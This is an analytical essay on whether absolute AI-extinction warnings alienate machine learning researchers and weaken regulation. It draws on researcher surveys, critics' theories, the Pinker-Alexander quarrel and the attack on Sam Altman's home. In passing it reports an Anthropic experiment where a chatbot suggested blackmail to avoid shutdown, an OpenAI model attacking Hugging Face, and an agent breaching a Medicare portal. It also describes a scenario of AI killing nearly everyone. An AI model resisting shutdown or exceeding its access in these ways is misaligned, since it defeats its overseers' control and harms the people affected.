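Campaigners can pay people the public already likes to speak for them, though they can't arrange for a researcher to resign at the right moment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley whose members had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

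Paid videos get ControlAI far more views than its own YouTube channel does. The channel's videos had just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration had 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of SciShow had 1.8 million. These figures are much smaller than Coxon's, but people who start a video have at least chosen to watch it.

An outside speaker may not share the sponsor's views, however. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". His candour probably makes him more trustworthy in general but less useful to ControlAI. Other creators talk mostly about jobs or about AI systems behaving strangely, so their audiences may never hear the extinction argument.

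YouTube also provides the closest thing to a test of wording alone, since the speaker was the same and the date nearly so. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. YouTube might have started recommending the video anyway, but the change suggests that a more severe title attracts more viewers. It doesn't show that a more certain title would do the same, or that any of the viewers wanted AI to be regulated.

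Coxon's post shows that a warning can reach a huge audience without sounding certain. He and Hubinger alarmed senators with the word "could" and a 10% estimate. Nobody knows what would have happened if Coxon had written that AI *will* kill us all. The post might have spread even further, but Hubinger, who called the actual post correct, could hardly have said the same of that version.

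## How machine learning researchers respond to extinction messaging

Hubinger is one researcher, and reporters quoted him because he was alarmed. A senator who wants a second opinion will probably ask someone else in machine learning. Many of the people she could ask think AI might cause a catastrophe, but few are certain that it will. Most experts would therefore have to overstate their beliefs to endorse an absolutist message. Such a message may also make them less willing to help with regulation, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

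### How worried researchers are

Most figures on researchers' views come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them four times since 2016. In its 2024 survey, published in 2026, over half of 1,580 researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently and severely disempower it, and 72% wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, so few had a product to promote.

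The 2023 survey was larger, with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. The median answer was 5% on most versions and 10% on one. For their Harvard event, Kestin and Soares adapted a version on which the researchers' answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority of researchers must have given much higher numbers than the rest. The Harvard audience's median was 50% before Soares spoke, ten times the researchers' median.

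In 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues to take a survey, and 15% took part. If people who fear AI were more likely to respond, the results overstate the field's concern. In the worst case, if everyone who didn't respond would have put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction below 10%, the true share who put it at 10% or more was only about 6% to 8%.

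The survey is very unlikely to have drawn mainly researchers who were already worried about extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and that the group paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so hardly anyone quit because of the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines also gave a median extinction risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else.

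This last result shows that a few enthusiasts didn't produce the headline figure. But the figure may not reflect much expertise, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same median as the whole field. Members of the public also gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause in the first US survey by Coleman and colleagues. For many people, 5% may just mean "I doubt it, but I wouldn't rule it out". That explanation is less convincing for the large group who said 10% or more.

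### What worries them most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at University College London (UCL), surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%), jobs (7%) and hype (5%).

O'Donovan and colleagues think AI Impacts undermined its own findings by treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. In their view, asking researchers for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal technology", a phrase they take from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and worry more about how people will use it than about superintelligence.

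AI Impacts replies that its guesses are better than nothing, since any decision about whether to regulate AI already depends on someone's guess about the future. It also criticises the UCL survey for a response rate of 4%. The UCL team reports 7.6%, which is still lower than AI Impacts' own rate. Both UCL figures seem to come from the same list of 99,516 invitations. Of those invited, 7,595 people started the survey (7.6%), but the team analysed only 4,260 responses (4.3%).

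The surveys conflict less than they seem to. A researcher who sees a one in ten chance of extinction, but is sure that criminals will misuse AI, could still name misuse as her main worry. The 3% figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They used 51 categories, and the largest held less than 11% of responses. Alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and disempowerment (1%) were separate categories. Combining these with existential risk would give up to 10%, about the same as malicious use.

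Another UCL result is harder to reconcile with AI Impacts' figures. Of the researchers surveyed, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. Benefits would have to be enormous to balance a 10% chance of killing everyone. Perhaps researchers expect benefits that large, or the two surveys reached different kinds of people. But many people who write down 10% may not connect it with their general opinion of AI. If so, a campaigner who quotes their answers as a considered warning is relying on them too heavily.

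Some researchers object to being asked about extinction at all. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in an AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains of "baseless speculation about human extinction" that doesn't explain how it would happen, and says such talk distracts from more urgent problems. Grace answers that at least one survey should measure whether researchers believe in the risk.

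Van Erven's complaint that no mechanism is given is fair when applied to a survey question, but less fair when applied to MIRI, whose essay *The Problem* sets out a mechanism step by step. His complaint about distraction applies to anyone who raises extinction, however cautiously. A campaigner could not satisfy him by changing "will" to "might", because neither complaint is about certainty.

### From 10% to "everyone dies"

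Most researchers think extinction is far less likely than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, implies. AI Impacts' survey question also covers disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control, so someone who answers 10% may think extinction alone is less likely than that.

The title is a conditional claim, so a researcher could accept it and still put the risk of extinction at 10% if she doubted that anyone would build superintelligence. But in the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches humans across most mental work, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. AGI is less powerful than superintelligence, so a researcher could believe that AGI is inevitable and still doubt that anyone will build superintelligence. Still, anyone who thinks that AGI is inevitable and that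 extinction is 10% likely must expect humanity to survive AGI in most cases.

Individual researchers have given much higher estimates. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports estimates from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. Alexander reports those of Geoffrey Hinton and Daniel Kokotajlo. MIRI's figure is included for comparison.

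| Who | Chance that AI destroys humanity | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10% to 50% | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | About 80% | None given |
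| MIRI's research leadership | Above 90% | No aggressive government action soon |

Writers picked these people because they were alarmed, so they aren't a representative sample of the field. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the probability is effectively zero. But the table shows that MIRI's estimate is at the top of a continuous range. Williams's estimate and MIRI's both describe what will happen if governments do nothing. The difference between 70% and 90% hardly matters to a legislator, because nobody would knowingly permit either risk.

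Other researchers avoid numbers. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, once put the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI at 50%. But after Coxon resigned, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The word "meaningful" commits him to very little, since a senator might take it to mean 2% or 50%.

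Campaigners also need to check what a survey counts as a disaster. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a major harm event by 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median answer of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. An event that killed 50 people would qualify, as would one that caused $100 billion of damage and no deaths. The forecast is therefore a good argument for incident reporting but weak support for the claim that everyone will die.

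Researchers may agree more with the policies the book calls for than with its predictions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). "Slowing or stopping" covers everything from companies taking a little more care to the halt MIRI wants, so the survey doesn't show majority support for a halt. But it does suggest that researchers can support strong measures without being certain that AI will cause extinction, for example because they think a 10% risk is too high.

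### Why experts disagree

Campaigners who want to persuade the unconvinced researchers need to know what they disagree with. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 academics, engineers and AI safety researchers and found that their opinions fell into two clusters: in one they viewed AI as a controllable tool, and in the other as an agent that may come to resist control. People in the first cluster tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that operators can always switch off a misbehaving AI and that others exaggerate the danger.

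The people who worried least also knew least about AI safety research. One of the ideas Field asked about was instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This is one of the main steps in MIRI's argument, but 63% of the experts had either never heard of the term or heard of it and no more. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.)

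Field concludes that safety advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. That might work, and the newcomers in Kestin and Soares's audience did change their estimates more than anyone else. But researchers could also be unfamiliar with the concepts because they already doubt the risk. A researcher who is convinced that AI is a tool has little reason to read papers about it seizing power.

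The groups also disagree about machine learning itself. Field asked them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Other academics |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 |

Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, so their averages are rough, but the gaps are large. The first row matters most for the book, because the warning in its title applies only if somebody builds superintelligence with something like current techniques. A respondent who thinks these techniques can't even produce AGI will read the title as a warning about something that won't happen. A gentler tone wouldn't change her mind, but better AI systems might, and the systems of 2026 are far better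 than those she had in mind when she answered.

The survey also found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. Many of this group could presumably support a law on testing or incident disclosure if someone presented the risk as modest but real. If absolutist messaging drives away any potential supporters of regulation, they are probably people like these.

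Outright hostility to safety work was less common, with only 17% agreeing that it often slows progress and wastes time. But Field's survey had a 10% response rate, and people who consider the subject a waste of time probably didn't respond.

### What researchers dislike about the warnings

In the pilot study *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) showed introductory texts on AI safety to 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each text, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

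The researchers preferred technical writing by other machine learning researchers. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt ranked highest. Long philosophical arguments by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people in AI safety tend to admire, ranked lowest. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for something "realistic" instead of "speculative". Some disliked the emphasis on fear or on existential risk.

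Several readers questioned whether the study shows that campaigners should sound more like engineers. One pointed out that Steinhardt hardly mentions existential risk, so researchers may have liked his posts because they contained nothing to object to. Another noted that an article with no connection to AI risk could have ranked first, since Gates and Burns didn't ask whether anything had changed the researchers' minds. A third suspected that reputation mattered, and that researchers find a claim thought-provoking when it comes from someone they respect but speculative when it comes from a stranger. He wanted the experimenters to test this by swapping the authors' names. Gates agreed that status was important but doubted that they could afford the test.

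None of the texts was absolutist. Carlsmith, whose work ranked last, had made a heavily hedged claim, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. The evidence from 28 readers is weak, but it suggests that adding a probability doesn't help much with people who dislike the subject. Steinhardt's success suggests that it may help more to describe how actual AI systems behave and let readers draw some of the conclusions.

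Commenters disagreed about that remedy. One recommended starting with ideas that fit a researcher's existing views and only later imply something new. Another found this frightening because it sounded like choosing arguments for their persuasiveness rather than their truth. The first replied that he would be happy for his opponents to do the same to him. He has a point as long as every step is true, and a good physics teacher does much the same. But Soares could object that a speaker who saves the alarming part for a later conversation may never get to have that conversation.

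People inside AI safety have their own theories about what puts researchers off. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what mistakes the movement had made, and their answers differed. Common ones included relying too much on theory, being insular, putting people off with "weird or extreme views" and calling for an unhelpful pause. Others said the movement had sped up the race by supporting the leading AI companies, or had neglected policy, mistakes that MIRI's current campaign avoids.

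Everyone in these interviews already took the danger at least somewhat seriously, so they could only give their impressions of people who had been put off. Several criticised MIRI, but the interviewer found nobody from MIRI available to respond. The interviews are good evidence that by early 2024 moderates worried about alienating researchers, but they are weak evidence that any researchers had been alienated.

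### Objections to the message and to the messengers

Andrew Ng, one of the best-known opponents of extinction warnings, directs most of his anger in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* at organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI, such as the group behind the British trial. He does not object to certainty, and writes that he respects the "intellectual honesty" of anyone who sincerely fears human extinction, even though he deeply disagrees. He is pleased that his community "beat back" the extinction argument a couple of years ago, and he expects campaigners to replace it with arguments about warfare, the environment, jobs and children.

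Dropping extinction from the message may not improve a campaigner's relations with researchers. A campaigner who privately fears superintelligence but talks about data centres because that message tests better is doing what Ng condemns. Ng would presumably think better of Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe what they say, but he wouldn't support the halt they want, so his respect would do little to help them persuade legislators. Sincerity may matter more to a researcher who already favours some regulation, because she has to decide whether to associate herself publicly with the campaigner.

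Ananya Karanam, a member of the UCL team, objects to how such warnings portray the field. Her *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* opens with the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and contrasts it with what over 4,000 researchers told her team. The contrast is effective but doesn't refute the book. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't claim to speak for most researchers, and MIRI has said it doesn't expect to convince them. A poll about people's greatest worry also can't show what would happen if somebody built superintelligence.

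Karanam could have drawn a similar contrast with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, since a field in which 3% worry most about existential risk might not rank extinction from AI alongside nuclear war either. The book's title just made a better opening line. Critics can set a blunt message beside almost any survey and make the speaker look isolated, even when the message is sincere. A campaigner who says that about half of the researchers in one large survey put the risk at 10% or more is much harder to embarrass.

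### How losing researchers would hurt regulation

Suppose that absolutist messaging does put some researchers off. Regulation could suffer in three places, and the damage would be quite uneven.

Legislators need expert witnesses. A congressional committee that knows dozens of researchers who would speak for a safety bill can still find witnesses if a few decline, but a state legislature may know only one. Suppose, for illustration, that each willing witness independently has a 20% chance of staying away because she doesn't want to be mistaken for a doomer. A committee with three such witnesses would lose all of them less than 1% of the time, while a committee with one would lose her 20% of the time. Alienating researchers would therefore do the most harm in places where few experts live, or on technical questions that few people understand.

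Disagreement among experts can also give politicians a reason to wait. But hearings often include witnesses from both sides, so the public may see an even split whether a tenth of the field objects or half of it does. Ng and LeCun are enough to represent the opposition, so a message that annoys another thousand ordinary researchers would barely change what viewers see. A message that turned Hinton or Bengio against regulation would matter much more, but both have moved toward supporting it.

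Cooperation inside AI companies is the least visible of the three. Laws that require testing and incident disclosure depend on employees to design tests honestly and report incidents they could have kept quiet. If employees think cranks wrote the law, they may do the minimum. Regulators would struggle to notice, since a badly designed safety test can look much like a good one.

### Whether the wording has driven anyone away

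Nobody has shown that absolutist messaging caused any of this. Researchers who reject the warnings mostly seem to have disagreed with them from the start. Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, a decade before the book. In the UCL survey, 10% of researchers who doubted that AGI was inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who thought it was inevitable. Irritation with dramatic claims thus goes along with a technical opinion about where AI is heading. The hype also includes AI companies' promises, so campaigners aren't solely to blame for it.

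Researchers' estimates don't show a backlash either. According to AI Impacts, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016. Between those dates, extinction by AI went from an obscure topic to front-page news, and Yudkowsky published his article in TIME. If the publicity had persuaded or repelled the typical researcher, the median would probably have moved. But a median can miss changes in opinion when so many people answer 5%. This one also measures only belief, so it wouldn't show whether a researcher who still puts the risk at 5% had decided never to share a platform with anyone from MIRI.

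An experiment could test whether absolutist messaging changes researchers' willingness to advise legislators. AI Impacts surveys well over a thousand researchers at a time, so it could show half of them a short absolutist article and the other half a hedged one with the same policy demand. It could then ask whether they would advise a legislator on an AI safety bill, and pass on the names of those who said yes. If about half of the researchers agreed, a survey the size of the 2024 one would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 7 percentage points between the groups. Field ran a similar experiment in which each expert read one of four texts, but fewer than 30 people read each text, which is enough to detect only very large effects, and none of the texts was absolutist.

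Until someone runs such a test, the fairest reading is that most opposition among researchers comes from prior disagreement about AI. Absolutist wording may alienate some researchers with intermediate views, such as those in Field's survey who thought the risks were overstated but that their colleagues should still be concerned about them.

### What AI company employees were willing to sign

The best evidence of how many researchers will publicly support a hedged message is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July 2026, ten months after the book. It had 1,134 signatures by the end of the day. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total a day later at 1,224. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists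 of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

The letter begins by saying that AI could make the future "dramatically better". It then warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace deliberately. Nolan calls the wording careful and slightly vague, which it had to be for rivals with very different opinions to sign it. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her he had talked to many of the signatories and "they don't want a pause". They want to be able to slow down later, with a third party checking that everyone else does too.

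Most of them probably wouldn't have signed a more absolute text. Someone who doesn't want a pause today can't sign a demand for a halt, and Nanda, whose estimate is "at least 10%", couldn't sign a prediction that everyone will die. The people who fear extinction most didn't see the milder letter as a betrayal. Mowshowitz, who writes often about the danger that AI will kill everyone, called it the most important open letter in years and said it had increased his hope of survival.

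The letter is also evidence against the idea that MIRI has made concern about AI unrespectable inside the companies. If the book had done serious damage of that kind, more than a thousand employees would not have signed a related warning within a year. But the letter can't show that the book helped. It came soon after the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face, and Nolan describes widespread alarm about the attack both inside and outside the companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signatories felt a general unease with several causes.

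Signing was also fairly safe, since it did not put employees of OpenAI or Anthropic at odds with their leadership. Both companies endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, kept their names off the public list.

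Coxon thinks this kind of caution is normal. In the thread that made him famous, quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If he is right, public statements understate how worried these people are, and a legislator would learn more from them in a closed meeting than at a hearing. Absolutist campaigners could make candour easier, because an employee who puts the risk of extinction at 10% sounds moderate next to them. They could also make it harder if she expects headlines to call her a doomer. The Extinction Rebellion and animal rights experiments don't settle which effect is more common among researchers, because they tested members of the public, who didn't have to worry about how colleagues or an employer would react.

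## How opponents use the message against regulation

An AI company employee can't keep headlines from calling her a doomer just by choosing her words carefully. People use the label for Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but also for Scott Alexander, who thinks humanity will probably survive. Calling someone a doomer doesn't explain why she is wrong, so critics usually add a theory about why she fears AI. The five main theories come from both the left and the right and often contradict each other.

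### Where critics think the fear comes from

The simplest theory is that people have panicked. Lind (2026) makes a more moderate argument than his title, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, suggests. He argues that AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence, so governments should rely mainly on existing laws and modify them where necessary. He claims support from both President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Trump did say that the existing justice system could deal with bad uses of AI. But Khan wrote that officials "can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws", so she was not arguing against new laws. Existing law also works largely by punishing companies after they have hurt someone, which would be too late in the case of extinction.

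Other critics compare the fear to a religion. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, criticises AI companies for their fixation on a coming "machine god". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a related complaint from the psychologist, that people who worry about AI pile one dubious assumption on another, and that some of them had moved from preventing malaria to "seeding the galaxy with supercomputers". This may fairly describe how some people think, but a prediction can resemble a religious story and still be true, as with rising seas and Noah's flood.

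Korman also thinks the fear distracts people from ordinary dangers. He cites an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal, which he treats as a mundane security problem that the companies' obsession is making worse. Someone who fears superintelligence would draw nearly the opposite lesson, because an AI agent got into a real government system. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that extinction warnings make people care less about immediate harms.

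A fourth theory is that the warnings are advertising. *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) raised this possibility on a conservative blog two days after Coxon's post. Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect. He thinks the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else because it flatters the people who build AI to be thought geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. The industry may have spread the story, but it didn't invent it. Ball himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the warnings of the physicist Stephen Hawking, and OpenAI didn't exist until the end of 2015.

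Finally, critics accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, made this accusation about the laws that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports Sacks's argument that the rules would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, custom models that businesses use.

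These theories can't all be true of the same person. Someone who has panicked isn't running a clever sales campaign. Warnings that distract everyone from regulation are also a strange way to bring it about, unless the plan is to replace rules on present harms with rules on imaginary ones, as some critics believe. A contradiction between Lind and Ball doesn't refute either of them. But opponents of regulation don't have to agree on a theory. A senator who rejects the idea that Geoffrey Hinton is advertising Google's products can still decide that Hinton has panicked.

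### Whether AI companies invented the fear

Alexander has the best replies to the marketing theory. He points out that experts with nothing to sell, such as the academics AI Impacts surveyed, are just as worried as company employees. Many people also gave up money to warn the public. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun says he isn't worried, even though he runs an AI company worth $3 billion and would profit from stoking fear if the marketing theory were right.

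Alexander's other evidence is when Amodei raised concerns about AI. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky and others about how to reduce the danger from superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet, and Amodei didn't work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an ordinary employee at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. An adviser he hired that year suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. According to the adviser, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

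If the warnings are marketing, they are bad marketing. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and White House advisers regard AI leaders as a serious political liability, partly because those leaders keep talking about catastrophe. Fortune (2026) cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of US voters had a positive view of AI and 46% a negative one. The warnings might still impress investors, who could conclude that anything so dangerous must be very powerful. But a company could impress investors and annoy fewer people by talking about curing cancer instead.

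All this shows that Amodei is probably sincere, but not that his proposals are good for anyone but Anthropic. He could fear extinction for thirteen years and still prefer the rules that are easiest for his own company to follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that the concern is genuine but doesn't want Amodei to have so much power over the rules, since Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf and Noah share Sacks's suspicion of the companies but draw the opposite conclusion about regulation.

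The strength of Sacks's objection depends on what a law would cost and whom it would cover. If complying cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would have to close. This would be a serious problem if the law covered both. However, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the proposals as rules for frontier companies, which would exempt most start-ups. VandeHei and Allen instead reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially when people can download and alter them. Supporters of regulation can't easily use both replies, because exempting small models would leave their risks unaddressed, while covering them would strengthen Sacks's objection.

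When Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down, as *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports. They don't need it, and Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by six weeks. But its rivals didn't have to wait, and a company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful one. Amodei answers that only a law can make everyone comply.

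MIRI is much less vulnerable than Amodei to the charge of seeking regulatory capture. It sells no AI models, and the halt it wants would cost Anthropic far more than it would cost any start-up. In this respect, the absolutist demand has an advantage over a moderate one. Critics can't plausibly accuse Yudkowsky of trying to protect his market share, so they have to call him hysterical or say he is in a cult.

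### What Pinker and Alexander disagree about

In the autumn of 2026, Alexander used X to challenge Pinker to a public debate about AI, with money at stake, but Pinker declined. *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026) appeared with a subtitle that called the dangers of AI real but said that "doomerism may be counterproductive". The two men then published long replies, arguing about facts and insulting each other.

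The main factual dispute between Pinker and Alexander is about intelligence. Pinker objects to treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals to humans to superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers that his own argument doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He says that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He adds that AI systems' abilities tend to rise together, so the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts.

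Alexander has the stronger argument here. In 2022, GPT-3 couldn't work out that two trophies plus one makes three, and Pinker doubted that larger models would fix such mistakes. GPT-4 could count the trophies. In 2023, Pinker also doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. More recently, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Pinker is still right that even a brilliant system needs experiments to learn some things. That might slow a superintelligence down, but it wouldn't necessarily make it safe. Alexander's evidence is about what AI can do, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence would want to harm us.

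The dispute about tone is easier to follow but less useful. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he had proposed a debate only because Californian law forbids duels. He also imagined reading Pinker's words aloud on stage and asking "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, used those words as a section heading. He began with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Then he quoted a comic song about nuclear war. Quoting the scenario next to a comic song makes it sound absurd but isn't evidence against it.

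Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), Pinker mocked him for this, dismissing such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Pinker may be right that the number is little better than a guess, but other critics complain that Yudkowsky doesn't give a probability, so a careful speaker can't satisfy both kinds of critic.

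Robbins, who writes her satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, also notices that the two men agree on policy. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants a ban. If she is right, a legislator could ignore most of the quarrel and ask them both to support the same bill.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Opponents of absolutist messaging also make a much graver accusation, that it leads to violence. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. He allegedly told security guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail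 at Sam Altman*).

Most of the evidence about his motive comes from a document that police say they found on him. It expressed opposition to AI companies' executives and included a passage on "our impending extinction". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) adds that, according to the federal complaint, he wrote that he planned to kill Altman and appeared to list the names of other AI chief executives. If the document is his, fear of extinction was clearly part of his thinking.

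A court has not yet decided how much other factors contributed. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May, and The Washington Times (2026) quotes his lawyer blaming "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". She also said he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. WBOC, a local broadcaster, reported that a judge had granted her request for a mental health evaluation. Someone also fired a gun at Altman's home within three days of the firebombing, but *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the authorities named hatred of AI as the motive only for the first attack.

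Some people in the industry and the White House immediately blamed the doomers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, connected the attack to their "very, very negative and dark view of humanity" and said that putting such ideas into the world has consequences. Wright (2026) reports in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, slightly misquoted the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book and called the attack "the logical outcome" of that title.

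Safety groups condemned the violence. The Future of Life Institute's president said that violence and intimidation "of any kind" had no place in the debate. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages but had no other role in the group. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, didn't think it was fair to blame the AI safety community. But he admitted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme acts, and said preventing this takes continual effort.

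Lehane's critics replied that AI executives had been making similar warnings for years. Gizmodo complained that the people now telling everyone to calm down had warned Congress about the technology while trying to sell it to the government. This is a good reply to Lehane, whose own chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But it doesn't defend the warnings, which could still make violence more likely even though Altman made some of them.

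Wright distinguishes between contributing to a crime with words and being responsible for it, and he thinks careful people should use this distinction to improve their messages. He also suggests that another possible cause is that rich opponents of regulation seem to be blocking the normal political route. Brockman, for example, has given $50 million to a political fund that campaigns against AI rules and the candidates who support them. Wright's theory is as speculative as Krishnan's, since neither man knows what Moreno-Gama was thinking. If Krishnan is right, campaigners should speak less about extinction, but if Wright is right, they need to show frightened people that lawful politics can work.

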